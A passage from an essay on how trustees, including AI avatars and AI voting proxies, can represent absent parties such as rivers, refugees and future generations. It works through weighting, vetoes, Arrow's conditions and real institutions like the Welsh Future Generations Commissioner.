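The Welsh commissioner is a human version of the consultant. Scheuermann and Aristidou are more cautious about the two roles with a right to decide, because it is unclear who would be responsible for a bad decision. They suggest that the people affected and subject experts should choose the role and check the outputs. They also want builders to disclose their training data, and users to learn enough about AI to question it.

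They are less careful about the optimizer, which they describe as making decisions objectively, even though somebody has to choose what it optimizes. Two agencies using the same system will fund different projects if one scores them by the number of species saved and the other by hectares of habitat. The choice of score is a judgement about what matters in nature, and the optimizer cannot explain or defend that judgement because it has no right to speak.

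Most of their existing examples also have little to do with absent parties. In 2018, the software company Salesforce used an AI system in executive meetings to provide information about sales and customers. A rum producer and an IT company gave AI systems leadership positions. The closest example is a London exhibition by the conservation charity WWF, in which an AI narrator described possible futures for Britain's environment. The exhibition gave policymakers and activists something to discuss, but it had no role in an actual decision.

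To see how such a system would work, imagine that the council in the valley buys one to speak for the river below the dam. A builder would have to make choices at each step:

1. **The instruction.** The builder writes what the system should represent. "Speak for the river as it is now" and "speak for all life in the valley" could lead to different answers about the reservoir.
2. **The documents.** The builder collects fish surveys, flow records, planning reports and perhaps interviews with the fishing community. If the dam company paid for most of the surveys, its assumptions will be common in the collection.
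3. **The search.** When a councillor asks a question, software picks out a few passages that seem relevant and passes them to a language model. A question about jobs may bring up nothing about silt.
4. **The model.** The model writes an answer from the instruction, the passages and what it learned in training. Another company has probably trained it, to be polite and balanced among other things, and a balanced answer may not be what a river's advocate should give.
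5. **The form of the answer.** The builder decides whether the council gets a list of risks, a score, a vote, or a speech that begins "I am the river".

Speaking as the river in the first person adds no information, but could matter a great deal. A councillor can challenge a list of risks by asking where each number came from. A first-person speech makes the same numbers sound like the river's testimony, even though they come from other sources.

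### Avatars of refugees

Researchers have also built AI characters to represent living people. *AI Agents in Global Governance* (Albrecht, 2025), an article published by Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, describes "Ask Amina/Ask Abdalla", an experiment at the United Nations University. The two characters represent a refugee and a combatant in the border region between Sudan and Chad. Users talk to a 3D avatar, and a language model writes its answers using a collection of documents. A second AI system, which the project calls an "anthropologist agent", chooses documents that are meant to be representative.

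Albrecht suggests such avatars could help assess needs where surveys are too dangerous, train diplomats to negotiate, or test a policy before anyone presents it to the affected communities. Training diplomats seems the safest use, since a mistake would mostly waste the diplomats' time, while a mistake in a needs assessment could result in a camp getting food when it needed medicine.

He works on the project and calls early experiments in the field promising, but gives no figures. His main claim is that the answers closely match the views of the affected population. Putting the same questions to Amina and to a few hundred refugees would test this. Until then, the anthropologist agent is a weak safeguard, because it is another AI system deciding which documents represent the refugees.

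Albrecht himself says that people have a right to participate, and warns that they may lose trust in the UN if avatars replace them. He wants affected communities to know about the avatars and be able to opt out. This would give refugees some of the control that Pitkin thought people must have over their representatives. Rivers and future generations cannot opt out, so avatars that represent them would lack this safeguard.

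### Language models that vote for shareholders

A proposal for shareholder votes shows in more detail how AI representatives could turn individual views into a collective decision. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote on investors' behalf without knowing what those investors want. When the fund company Vanguard let some investors choose a voting policy, only 2% did. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving each investor a language model that predicts how they would vote.

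The system would collect background information, answers to multiple-choice questions and longer explanations of each investor's views. A builder could include this material in the model's instructions or use it to retrain the model. For each proposal, the model estimates the probability $\pi_i$ that investor $i$ would approve. The fund then adds up the estimates in proportion to the money that each person has invested, $s_i$:

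$$\text{support} = \sum_i v_i\,\pi_i, \qquad v_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Fulay and colleagues would let the builder either keep each probability or round it to a yes or no before adding. This sounds like a technical detail, but it can reverse the result. Suppose that Ann has invested £60,000, Ben £30,000 and Cara £10,000. The model gives Ann a 40% chance of supporting a climate proposal and gives the others 90% each. With the probabilities, support is

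$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.60$$

so a fund that votes with the majority approves the proposal. With rounding, Ann counts as a no and the others as a yes, support falls to 0.40, and the fund rejects it. Nobody has changed their mind.

Fulay and colleagues call AI representatives incorruptible. A language model has no desire for a bribe, but the company that runs it can shift a million investors' votes at once by changing one line of its instructions, which would be much easier than bribing a million investors. They recommend oversight and clear communication about what the representatives do, and acknowledge that investors who delegate everything may stop paying attention.

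One hope is that better models could eventually predict how an investor would vote if they had far more time and knowledge. This would change the investor's representative from a delegate into a trustee of the kind Burke defended. It would also make mistakes harder to detect, because if the model voted against the investor's stated view, its builder could always reply that the investor would have agreed after reading the documents.

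### How well do models reproduce real people's views?

Fulay and colleagues present no accuracy results of their own but rely on several earlier studies. In one of these, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to compare the answers of nine language models with those of 60 groups, such as older people or members of a political party. The gap between the models and the groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. This gap remained when the researchers told a model to answer as a member of a particular group. Widowed people and people over 65 were among the groups whose views the models reflected badly.

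Models do better when they have detailed information about one person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues arranged two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans about their lives. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a large social survey as that person. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, because people do not always repeat their own answers. The models matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own. If Ann repeats 80% of her answers after two weeks and her model gets 68% of them right, its score is 68/80, or 85%.

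The model's accuracy also differed less between racial and political groups when it was given interviews instead of only demographic descriptions. This is fairly strong evidence that a language model can stand in for a living person who has talked to it for two hours. It is weaker evidence that a model could do so in a dispute over a new dam, because survey questions are general and the participants' answers did not depend on what other people in the room said. Newer models may do better than those in either study, but researchers would have to ask real people to find out.

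Park and colleagues needed their participants twice, first to give interviews and then to check the predictions. People who will live in 2150 can do neither, and neither can rivers. A model asked to speak for future people has to extend the views of people who have already written something, and a confident tone doesn't show whether it has extended them in the right direction.

Scheuermann and Aristidou mention AlphaGo, the AI system that found new strategies in the board game Go, as an example of AI going beyond what people have written. AlphaGo played millions of games against itself and could discard bad strategies because the rules of Go determine who wins. A model that invents wishes for people in 2150 has no comparable result to check them against.

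Researchers could use the past to estimate roughly how reliable these predictions are. They could train a model only on texts from before 1950, use it to predict what people in 2020 would want from a town's river, and compare the prediction with recent surveys. A poor match would be a good reason not to trust a similar model's predictions about 2150, though a close match would be less conclusive because the next century may not resemble the last.

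When an AI system speaks for a river, scientists can test its prediction that a dam will halve the number of eels, but not its claim that the river would rather keep the eels than gain a reservoir of carp. Human role-players have the same problem. In 2024, DemNext, a research group on democracy, reviewed European experiments in which people spoke as trees, animals or rivers. It found that the exercises might help participants see other perspectives, but warned against using them to claim legitimacy for decisions on nature's behalf. Replacing the role-player with an AI does not remove this objection, and may make it easier to overlook because the AI draws on so much data.

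### Absent parties in an AI's training

An absent party may not need a spokesperson in the room if the AI that gives advice already takes its interests into account. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an early and ambitious proposal of this kind, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should aim for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Fulay and colleagues drew their idea about better-informed investors from this proposal. Whales and future people would count to the extent that living people, improved in these ways, would care about them. This dependence on living people's concern is a weakness, and Stone's argument about whales had a similar one.

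Companies now write documents that describe how their AI should behave. A 2023 version of Anthropic's, which it calls a constitution, included a principle that the model should prefer answers a non-Western audience would be less likely to find harmful or offensive. The principle treats a culture as an audience that might take offence. A model could follow it and still help a school system replace a small language with a large one, as long as its answers were worded politely.

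The version that Anthropic published in January 2026 goes further. Among the many values it lists for Claude to weigh are human communities and traditions, and the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally. The fish below the dam might qualify, but the river would not if Feinberg was right that a river has no interests. A language could count only under communities and traditions. The list does not rank these values against each other or against the benefits of innovation, so Claude has to weigh them case by case.

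Anthropic's staff write the text and can revise it, but AI models also help determine what it requires. During training, a model may compare two possible answers and choose the one that fits the text better, and these choices then shape the next model. For example, a planner might ask for help with the dam, and one draft answer might mention the fish while a shorter one covers only electricity. If the model usually prefers the shorter draft, later models will learn that the welfare of non-human beings rarely needs a mention, even if nobody at Anthropic decides this and the published text stays the same.

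Developers could ask the public to write an AI model's principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a model and vote on them. This made the process more democratic for the participants, but a rule about unborn people or a river could be included only if participants proposed it and enough of them voted for it. Non-Americans, such as Māori speakers in New Zealand, could not vote.

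An outside trustee could do more by checking how a trained model behaves. Te Mātāwai, for example, could write 200 requests for advice about schools, broadcasting and family life, and have fluent speakers judge whether the answers would help or harm the Māori language. The speakers could publish the results, including any disagreements with each other or with the company's reading of its own text. A river's guardian could run a similar test with questions about dams and farming. Neither would have a right to make the company change anything, and they would have to persuade the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can replace directors, that the company should.

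## How a trustee's voice enters a collective decision

If Te Mātāwai found that an AI model's advice was harming the Māori language, someone would still have to weigh that harm against the model's benefits to everyone else. The same problem arises whenever a trustee's view conflicts with the interests of individuals. An authority can add the trustee's score to the individuals' total, give the trustee a vote or a veto, or limit the trustee to advising.

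### Adding a trustee to the planner's sum

The planner in the opening example added up what the dam was worth to each resident. To include a trustee, the planner needs one more term:

$$W(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x) + \lambda T(x)$$

Here $x$ is an option, such as building the dam or leaving the river alone. Person $i$ gains $u_i(x)$ from that option, the trustee gives it the score $T(x)$, and $\lambda$ is the trustee's weight. The planner chooses the option with the highest $W$.

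To keep the numbers small, suppose that the valley has only 100 people. The dam would benefit 70 of them by 1 unit each and cost the other 30 people 1 unit each. Without the dam, nobody gains or loses anything. The river's trustee gives "no dam" a score of 1 and the dam a score of 0. Then

$$W(\text{dam}) = 70 - 30 + 0 = 40, \qquad W(\text{no dam}) = 0 + \lambda$$

The dam wins if $\lambda$ is below 40 and loses if it is above 40.

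The residents' interests don't determine $\lambda$, so a planner who knew everything about all 100 people would still not know which weight to use. The planner builds the dam if the weight is 39 and leaves the river alone if it is 41, though each resident would gain or lose the same amount from the dam in both cases.

The weight also means nothing until someone defines the trustee's scale. If the trustee scored options from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a weight of 4 would have the same effect as a weight of 40 on the original scale. Even on a fixed scale, the trustee has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the trustee's honest score for a dam with a good fish pass is 0.6. The trustee's preference for no dam is then worth only $0.4\lambda$, so the weight would have to exceed 100 to stop the dam. A trustee with a weight of 45 could stop it by claiming that the score was 0. Scientists can check some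 of the claims behind a score, such as how many fish will get past the dam, but not how much a fish is worth.

### Looking for a weight

If the planner asked residents how much they would pay to keep the river as it is, the answers would measure how much the residents care about the river. The residents' own gains and losses should already include this concern.

Earlier decisions might narrow the range. If the valley's officials once refused a quarry worth 25 units to protect the river, and later approved an equally damaging road worth 60, the river's implied weight lies between 25 and 60. Using that range would make the planner more consistent, but it would not settle a dispute over a dam worth 40. It would also give the river whatever weight past officials thought it deserved.

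The weight is easier to justify for a trustee for future people, because the trustee's score can use the same units as everyone else's. Suppose that 1,000 later residents would each lose 0.05 units from the damage to the river. The trustee gives the dam a score of −50 and no dam a score of 0. With a weight of 1, the dam's total is $40 - 50 = -10$, and it loses. The reason for choosing 1 is that a unit counts the same whoever receives it.

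Zwarthoed (2018) notes in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, a survey of the philosophical debate, that future people outnumber the living, so giving each of them one vote might give the future excessive priority. With 10,000 later residents, a loss of 0.005 units each would outweigh the gain from the dam. A planner who lowered the weight to prevent this would again be choosing a number without a clear reason.

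The dam may also change who is born, because it changes where people live and whom they meet. The people who grow up beside the reservoir would then be different people from those who would have grown up beside the river, so they cannot complain that the dam made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The planner can still compare total welfare with and without the dam. But Thompson (2010) points out in *Representing Future Generations* that a rule that maximises total welfare favours a larger population even if each person's life gets much worse.

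### Counting the same concern twice

Suppose that, of the 30 people who lose from the dam, ten lose only because they value the river for itself. They do not fish, swim or own land beside it. The residents' total already includes their concern, and the trustee now speaks for the river as well.

The planner can avoid counting this concern twice by moving it to the trustee and setting those ten losses to zero. The residents' net gain from the dam rises to $70 - 20 = 50$, so the trustee needs a weight above 50 to stop the dam. A trustee with a weight of 45 can stop the dam if the planner leaves the ten people's concern in the residents' total, but not if the planner moves it.

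One could reply that this is not double counting. When a child is hurt, the parents' distress and the child's injury are separate harms, and perhaps the ten people's sadness and the damage to the river are separate too. This reply depends on the river having a good of its own, which Feinberg denied. The political theorist Robert Goodin, whose argument Zwarthoed summarises, suggests that nature's interests are "encapsulated" in those of people who sympathise with it. If nature counts only in this way, the residents' total already includes the river, and the trustee's term adds nothing new.

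A planner who separates these concerns should also separate them for the people who gain. Each of the 70 might gain 1.2 units from cheaper electricity and lose 0.2 from regret about the river. If the planner moves this regret to the trustee too, the residents' net gain becomes $84 - 20 = 64$, and the weight needed to stop the dam rises again. In practice, few people could say how much they care about a river for its own sake and how much for their Sunday walks.

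### One trustee or three

A single trustee with a weight of 15 cannot stop the dam. But suppose the government appoints three trustees, one each for the river, the forest and the lake, and gives each a weight of 15. If all three give "no dam" a score of 1 and the dam a score of 0, their combined weight is 45 and the dam loses, even though the valley and its residents are the same as before.

Opponents of the dam therefore have a reason to campaign for more trustees. The dam company could respond by asking for a trustee for the climate, who might prefer hydropower to coal. Zwarthoed discusses a related objection, called the inflation of representation, that if future generations have representatives, then foreigners, animals, trees and even stones might qualify for them too. She answers that the reasons for representing future people do not automatically extend to everything else. Her answer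 helps decide who qualifies, but not how many trustees one valley should have.

The government could instead fix the combined weight at 15 and divide it among the trustees. Three trustees would then have 5 each, and appointing more would not raise their combined weight. But the river's weight would fall from 15 to 5 because the forest and the lake had gained trustees, even though the river was no less important. The Whanganui settlement partly avoids the problem by treating the whole river system as one legal person, but a neighbouring forest could still get its own trustee.

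### Overruling everyone

If engineers improve the dam so that all 100 residents gain 1 unit each, a trustee with a weight of 101 would still stop it. This breaks the Pareto principle, under which the collective ranking should place one option above another if everyone prefers it. If no resident can gain more than 1 unit, a weight above 100 also produces an imposition, because "no dam" ranks first whatever the residents want. A much smaller weight can overrule all the residents if they gain little. If each gains only 0.1 units, the total is 10, and a weight of 15 is enough to stop the dam.

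Giving a trustee a say is easier to defend when the trustee speaks for future people. The living residents may all agree because the people who would suffer have not been born, so the agreement is not really unanimous. With a river, there is no missing person who disagrees, so a defender has to argue that keeping the river intact matters even if damaging it would leave nobody, now or later, worse off.

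A law could forbid the trustee to overrule unanimous residents, but then a single resident could decide the outcome. Suppose that the trustee has a weight of 120 against the dam, that 99 residents gain 1 unit each from it, and that one resident loses 1 unit. The residents' total is 98, so the trustee stops the dam. If that one resident changes sides, the trustee can no longer overrule the residents, and the dam goes ahead. The company building the dam would therefore have a strong incentive to pay that resident to support it.

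### Seats and vetoes

Few governments give a trustee an explicit weight. They are more likely to offer a seat on a committee, where the trustee's influence depends on the voting rule and on how the other members vote.

A committee of five, including the trustee, might need three votes to approve a dam. A member is decisive if changing their vote would change the result. With an ordinary vote, the trustee is decisive only when exactly two of the other four members support the dam. If approval also requires the trustee's consent, the trustee is decisive whenever at least two of the others support it.

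| Other members in favour | Number of combinations | Trustee decisive with an ordinary vote? | Trustee decisive if consent is required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No | No |
| 1 | 4 | No | No |
| 2 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | No | Yes |

In a five-member body that decides by majority, the votes of any four members can fall in 16 combinations. An ordinary member, including a trustee without a veto, is decisive in the 6 combinations where exactly two of the other four vote yes. A trustee with a veto is decisive whenever at least two of the others vote yes, which happens in $6 + 4 + 1 = 11$ combinations. The veto reduces the other members' power, because each of them can then change the result only if the trustee and exactly one of the remaining three vote yes, which happens in 3 of the 16 combinations.

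This way of measuring voting power, known as the Banzhaf index, treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but real members have loyalties. If the other four always support the dam company, the trustee's ordinary vote never changes the outcome, while a veto can change it every time. A vote also conveys less information than a score, because it counts the same whether the dam would warm the water slightly or kill every fish.

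A veto makes any change harder. Five people can vote yes or no in 32 ways. Under majority rule, 16 of these approve a motion, but only 11 do if the trustee, who is one of the five, must consent. The trustee can therefore block a new dam on the river. The veto doesn't help if an old dam is already killing fish, because the committee has to vote to remove it and the trustee can't pass that motion alone.

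Tremmel (2021) argues in *Four Branches Model of Government* that offices for future generations should have the right to initiate laws, not to delay or prevent them, and that this ensures their democratic legitimacy. A trustee with this right could force the committee to vote on removing the old dam, though at least two other members would have to agree. The right to make proposals is much weaker than a veto for stopping a new dam. Which power is better depends on whether the main threat to the river is a new decision or an old one.

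### Advice

An adviser has no vote and no term in the planner's sum, so in effect the adviser has zero weight. Advice can change the decision only by changing what other people believe or want.

Suppose the river's trustee shows that silt will fill the reservoir early, so that each of the 70 people who expected to gain 1 unit will really gain 0.4. Their total falls to 28, less than the 30 units that the others lose, and the planner abandons the dam even though nobody has come to care more about the river. Changing what people want is usually harder. If the facts stay the same, the trustee has to turn at least 21 of the 70 supporters into opponents who each lose 1 unit, because the dam's net benefit starts at 40 units and each switch lowers it by 2.

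Making the trustee an adviser avoids most of the problems with weights. The planner does not need a value for $\lambda$, and the adviser cannot overrule the valley's residents when they are unanimous. Appointing three advisers instead of one adds nothing to the sum, though they may be more persuasive together. But people who understand the advice and still want cheap electricity can ignore it.

Rose's *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* (2024) compares existing bodies that speak for future people and finds that their formal power to influence decisions varies considerably. Most can state what they think future people need but often lack the power to act when ignored. Ludvig Beckman and Fredrik Uggla are more optimistic about ombudsmen for future generations. In Zwarthoed's summary, they argue that ombudsmen are more legitimate because they cannot force anyone to obey,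 and that existing offices have been effective without that power. The Welsh and Hungarian cases only partly support this, because advice sometimes came before a good decision but was rarely enough to explain it.

### Reserved seats in parliament

The philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren made an early case in 1983 for giving future people political representatives, an idea that later writers developed into reserved seats in parliament. They argued that future people deserve a voice because present decisions affect them. One objection is that the unborn cannot choose or instruct a representative. As Zwarthoed recounts, Kavka and Warren followed Feinberg in replying that having interests is enough, and they added that some of these interests are predictable. For example, people in 2150 will almost certainly need clean water and fresh air. Such needs give a representative a strong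 argument against a proposal to poison the river, but a weaker one against the dam, which would exchange one useful thing for another.

Kavka and Warren also considered the objection that parents and environmental groups already look after future people, but they doubted that this was enough. A newer version is harder to answer. If living people do not care about the future, they will choose poor representatives for it, and if they do care, the representatives are unnecessary. Zwarthoed replies that representation might change what people care about, for example by making legislators consider an issue they would otherwise overlook. The proxies in Kochi seem to have had this effect, though the ministers of the future in Dhaka did not.

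In 1996 the political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed that environmental groups should elect special members of parliament from among themselves. These groups would know about the environment and would punish a representative who neglected it. But their members would have two votes and everyone else only one. Dobson suggested they might give up their ordinary vote, which would solve that problem. Giving it up would not answer the objection in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations* (Ekeli 2016) that environmentalists are not the only people who care about posterity. Pensions and public debt also affect future people, and an environmental group has no special knowledge of either.

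Ekeli's earlier design gave every citizen two votes, one for ordinary representatives and one for representatives of the future. He suggested reserving about 5% of the seats for the latter. Special parties would compete for these seats, and courts would prevent ordinary parties from setting up imitations of them.

In a parliament of 100, a bill needs 51 votes to pass, so the five reserved members, voting together, could decide whether the dam is approved only if 46 to 50 of the other 95 members supported it. If those 95 were split like the valley's residents, about 66 would vote for the dam, and the reserved members would have to persuade at least 16 of them to change sides to block it.

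Ekeli accepts that a small group of representatives would have little voting power. He thinks their number matters less than the arguments and information they bring, and that they could trade votes on minor issues for support on vital ones. Trading would give them more influence, but to save a river, for example, they might have to support a bad pension law that future people would also have to pay for.

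He is more worried that citizens might use their second vote much as they use their first. A voter who wants cheap electricity can choose the future party that asks for the smallest sacrifice. Zwarthoed suggests that a separate ballot could still make people think about the difference between their own interests and those of their descendants, unless they are completely selfish. This is only a reasonable hope until someone tests it with an experiment comparing voters who have one ballot with voters who have two.

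Thompson argues that any quota for future people is arbitrary because they have no countable electorate, and that a fixed number of seats weakens the principle of equal representation. He also thinks it is a mistake to make representatives of the future look like ordinary ones. Strict rules about who may stand for election would make these representatives seem accountable to their supposed constituents, but would limit other people's freedom to form a party.

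### Delay by a minority

In *Constitutional Experiments*, Ekeli (2009) later proposed a way to protect future people without special seats. If at least one-third of legislators believed that a bill might seriously harm posterity, they could delay it until after the next election or demand a referendum, which would take place one to two years later.

The minority would first have to present a plausible case that the bill was harmful, and the minority's opponents would then have to rebut it. If the two sides disagreed about the evidence, a group such as 10% of the legislators could take the dispute to a constitutional court. A majority of legislators or voters would still make the final decision.

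In a 100-member parliament split like the valley, only 30 members would oppose the dam, four short of the 34 they need. Ekeli acknowledges this weakness, which he calls the problem of a permanent short-sighted supermajority. The rule works best when opinion is fairly divided.

With four more members, the minority could gain something even if it expected to lose the final vote. Suppose that the delay lasts four years and that residents value a benefit 3% less for each year they wait. The dam's net gain is then worth

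$$\frac{40}{1.03^4} \approx 35.5$$

so the delay costs the majority about 4.5 units. The majority would do better to accept a fish pass that costs 3 units than to wait. Ekeli hopes for exactly this effect, that legislators will write more careful bills because they expect to have to justify them. Israel's commissioner gained bargaining power in a similar way, though he was one official and not a third of parliament.

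Legislators who care nothing about the future could also use the rule to block a bill they dislike. Ekeli answers that they would struggle to present a plausible case, and that even a dishonest case might start a useful debate. He also expects voters to punish open abuse, which is less convincing because a party's voters may approve when it obstructs the government. The court is a better safeguard, but judges then have to weigh two uncertain predictions to decide whether a delay is justified.

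Both sides of a dispute may sincerely claim to speak for future people. Ekeli gives the example of a majority that wants more nuclear power to limit global warming and a minority that thinks it too dangerous. He does not consider this a serious problem, since the rule only delays the decision to give people longer to argue. But if the majority is right, the extra years of emissions harm future people, so a delay protects them only when waiting does less harm than acting too soon.

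People who are not legislators can be given the power to delay laws. The political scientist Tine Stein has proposed an ecological council whose members would serve a single nine-year term and could delay environmentally harmful laws. Because they could not be re-elected, they would not have to worry about being popular. But parliament would choose them, and Ekeli objects that the parties would fill the council with their own supporters, especially if it could delay a law for a long time.

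### Thompson's trustees of democracy

Thompson would give trustees the much narrower task of protecting later citizens' ability to govern themselves, not their welfare as a whole. He might say of the dam that nobody knows whether people in 2150 will want the river or the reservoir, but that they will need a fair way to decide.

Thompson's model is the Roman tribune of the plebs, an official who stood outside ordinary politics and could intervene to protect common citizens. Modern trustees could temporarily stop a law or government action that might seriously weaken democracy in the future, and an independent court would review their challenge. They could also require the government to publish a "posterity impact statement" justifying any such harm. Thompson presents these powers as speculative.

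Suppose the valley's government signs a contract promising the dam company an enormous payment if any later government removes the dam. Thompson's trustees could challenge this clause because it would limit what later majorities could do. They would have a much weaker case against the dam itself, even if it killed every fish in the river.

This narrow mandate makes the weight less of a problem. The less demanding version of Thompson's principle requires present citizens to leave later ones at least as much capacity to make collective decisions as they have themselves. Because this is a minimum standard, the trustees would not have to work out how much electricity a year of self-government is worth. A court would still have to decide whether a contract or constitutional rule fell below it, and people may disagree about that almost as strongly as about the river.

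Thompson argues that his principle would not stop future citizens from choosing a different kind of democracy, since they could still change the voting system or hold more referendums. A more serious objection is that a working parliament is little use to people who inherit a ruined environment. Thompson recognises that some environmental damage is irreversible, but he thinks that uncertainty about what future people want is a reason to leave most other questions out of the trustees' mandate. This seems too cautious where the harm is easy to predict. If a government poisons a valley's groundwater, for example, later residents may have all the democratic powers they need and still be unable to make the water safe.

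Thompson also worries that trustees might have too little power to protect anyone, or enough to pursue their own political aims. He thinks too little power is the more likely problem, which fits the record of most existing offices. He discusses two forms, a commission of experts and an assembly of ordinary citizens, and thinks the assembly would have more legitimacy because its members would at least resemble the people they represent.

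John has proposed filling such an assembly with randomly chosen citizens and later rewarding them according to how much they had improved the welfare of future people. The reward is meant to give them a stronger reason to do the job well, and so to make the trustee's score $T$ more accurate. It would not determine which weight $\lambda$ the planner should give that score.

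## Whether a trustee imposes one group's taste

Once a planner gives a trustee's score any weight, it matters whose opinion the score reflects. The main cases differ in who appoints the trustee, what the trustee can do and who can stop the trustee.

| Trustee | Appointed by | Mandate | Strongest power | Who can remove or curb it | Recorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Generations Commissioner, Wales | First Minister | Sustainable development, for people now and later | Review public bodies and make recommendations | Ministers control the budget | Ministers cancelled a motorway she opposed, partly for other reasons |
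| Sándor Fülöp, Hungary | Parliament, by two-thirds | A healthy environment | Ask a court to halt harmful activity | Parliament, by two-thirds | Won in District XV, lost at Szerencs |
| Shlomo Shoham, Israel | The Knesset | Bills that affect future generations | Ask for time to study a bill | The Knesset, which abolished the office | Bargaining power over bills |
| Te Pou Tupua, Whanganui River | Crown and iwi together | Four values in the Act | Act and sue in the river's name | Crown and iwi together | No measured change in the river |
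| Anyone, Ecuador | Nobody | Nature's constitutional rights | Sue for nature | Judges can reject the case | A court banned mining in Los Cedros |
| Atrato guardians, Colombia | Government and seven community organisations | The river's rights | Represent the river | Watchdogs report to the courts | Illegal mining continues |
| Committee of Representatives, Mar Menor | Two governments and the public | The lagoon's rights | Propose measures and monitor authorities | Anyone can sue without it | None clear yet |
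| Te Mātāwai, New Zealand | Iwi, Māori organisations and a minister | The Māori language | Approve a strategy and fund projects | Whoever appointed each member | NZ$11.4 million invested in a year, effect on families unclear |
| Next friend of Ram, Ayodhya | Himself, subject to the courts | The deity's interests | Sue for land | The courts | The deity won the land |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic | Existing trustees | The long-term benefit of humanity | Elect most of the board | Perhaps founders and employees together | Has elected directors, with no public test against profit |

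The rivers, deities and unborn people represented here did not choose their trustees. Te Mātāwai comes closest to being chosen by the people it represents, though Māori speakers act through organisations. In most cases in the table, someone other than the trustee makes the final decision. The clearest effects, in Ecuador and at Ayodhya, came from judges who had also heard the opposing side.

The people who can remove or curb a trustee are alive, and many of them appointed the trustee. They have little reason to stop a trustee whose taste they share.

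### When nobody can correct the trustee

Suppose that the valley has two candidates for the river's trustee. One is an angler who wants to add trout. The other is a biologist who wants to remove the trout, which people introduced a century ago, because she considers them a pest that eats the native fish. Both know and love the river, and both sincerely promise to protect its health. An MP also has to rely on personal opinion at times, but voters can object and elect someone else. The river can't object, so the winner's idea of a good river is treated as the river's interest.

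In *Representing people, representing nature, representing the world* (2001), the philosopher John O'Neill explained why this problem is hard to avoid. People can justify speaking for others if those others authorised them, can hold them to account, or belong to the same group. None of these applies to nature or future people. A claim to speak for them has to rest on "epistemic claims, coupled with care", meaning that the speaker knows a lot about them and cares about them, as both the angler and the biologist do.

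In notes for a Lancaster University course in 2005, O'Neill recalled that people once used similar reasoning to let husbands speak for their wives and masters for their servants. Burke called this "virtual representation", but even he required that somebody with the same interests have a real representative in parliament. Burke thought Irish Catholics failed this test, and O'Neill says nature and future people fail it too. One reply is that a river's trustee silences nobody, because a river, unlike a wife, cannot speak for itself.

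That reply leaves out other people. O'Neill's notes describe Nagarhole National Park in southern India, where the state forest department moved to evict 6,000 tribal people because they competed with tigers for game. A spokesperson for the Wildlife Conservation Society called relocating people from protected areas the most important step towards conservation. The biologists may have been right that people and tigers hunt the same animals, but that doesn't settle which of them should leave. In this case, the people who spoke for the tigers had more influence than the people who lived in the forest.

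Even the word "nature" can express one group's taste. Miguel, who lived beside a protected area in Spain's Sierra Nevada, had built the stonework in his house from stones he found in the mountains. He showed it to a visitor and said that it was nature and the park was artificial.

### A grateful child from 2050

Derek Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, openly invented a future person for his 2025–26 annual report. The foreword is in the voice of Ameerah, a ten-year-old from 2050, who thanks the people of the 2020s for clean air and for taking difficult decisions. She adds, "You said Cymru Can", which is the name of Walker's own strategy. Walker writes that he made each of his recommendations, on subjects from food security to fair pay, with Ameerah in mind.

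The commissioner's office wrote both the recommendations and Ameerah's reaction to them, so her approval is no evidence that the recommendations were good. A real child might be just as grateful, but she might also ask why the economy grew so slowly that her parents had to look for work in England. The trade union officer who found Walker's view of growth depressing could invent a different Ameerah who is equally pleased with a different Wales.

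The foreword does little harm, because everyone can see that Ameerah is invented and Walker cannot compel anyone to follow his advice. It would be more worrying if a commissioner used Ameerah to justify a veto. The office could easily improve on this by asking one of its critics to write a second foreword.

### An electorate of environmentalists

Andrew Dobson's 1996 proposal is the clearest example of one group choosing the representatives. Environmental groups would elect special members of parliament from among themselves to speak for future people and other species. According to Saward (2006), in *Representation*, these members would also debate which animals deserve more moral consideration than others and how far to represent each.

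According to Ekeli, the proposal trusts environmentalists with this job because they care about later generations and know about the environment. O'Neill says very similar grounds for speaking on others' behalf remain when nobody can authorise the speaker. Dobson adds accountability, because the groups could vote out a representative who neglected the future.

But this accountability makes the problem worse, because the representative answers to the group whose taste is in question. Suppose a representative decides that nuclear power would spare later generations more harm than it causes, but most environmental groups oppose it. The representative will probably lose the seat, whether or not the decision was right. Dobson himself expected a vote for future generations to be largely a vote for a particular kind of politics today. He offered this as a reason environmentalists might accept losing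 their ordinary vote, but it also gives everyone else a good reason to object.

Spain adopted a mild version of Dobson's proposal when it initially gave campaigners for the Mar Menor's rights most of the seats on the lagoon's main committee. The committee can propose and monitor but cannot pass laws, so farmers, who have no seats on it, have less to fear from it than they would from the members of parliament Dobson proposed.

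### Imposed and dictatorial rankings

The economist Kenneth Arrow defined two ways in which a collective ranking can ignore people. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, from 1950, he wrote $x\,R\,y$ when society ranks option $x$ at least as high as option $y$, and $x\,P\,y$ when it ranks $x$ strictly higher. A small letter, as in $P_i$, marks the ranking of person $i$. A rule for combining individual rankings is *imposed* if there is some pair of different options for which

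$$x\,R\,y \quad \text{whatever } R_1, \dots, R_n \text{ are}$$

so that society can never prefer $y$, even if everyone does. The rule is *dictatorial* if there is some person $d$ such that, for every pair of options,

$$x\,P_d\,y \;\Rightarrow\; x\,P\,y \quad \text{whatever everyone else prefers}$$

Fixing the ranking of a single pair of options is enough for imposition, and that ranking need not depend on what anyone currently wants. For example, under a permanent ban on dams, not building a dam always ranks above building one. A dictator's preference has to prevail for every pair of options, but the dictator can change it.

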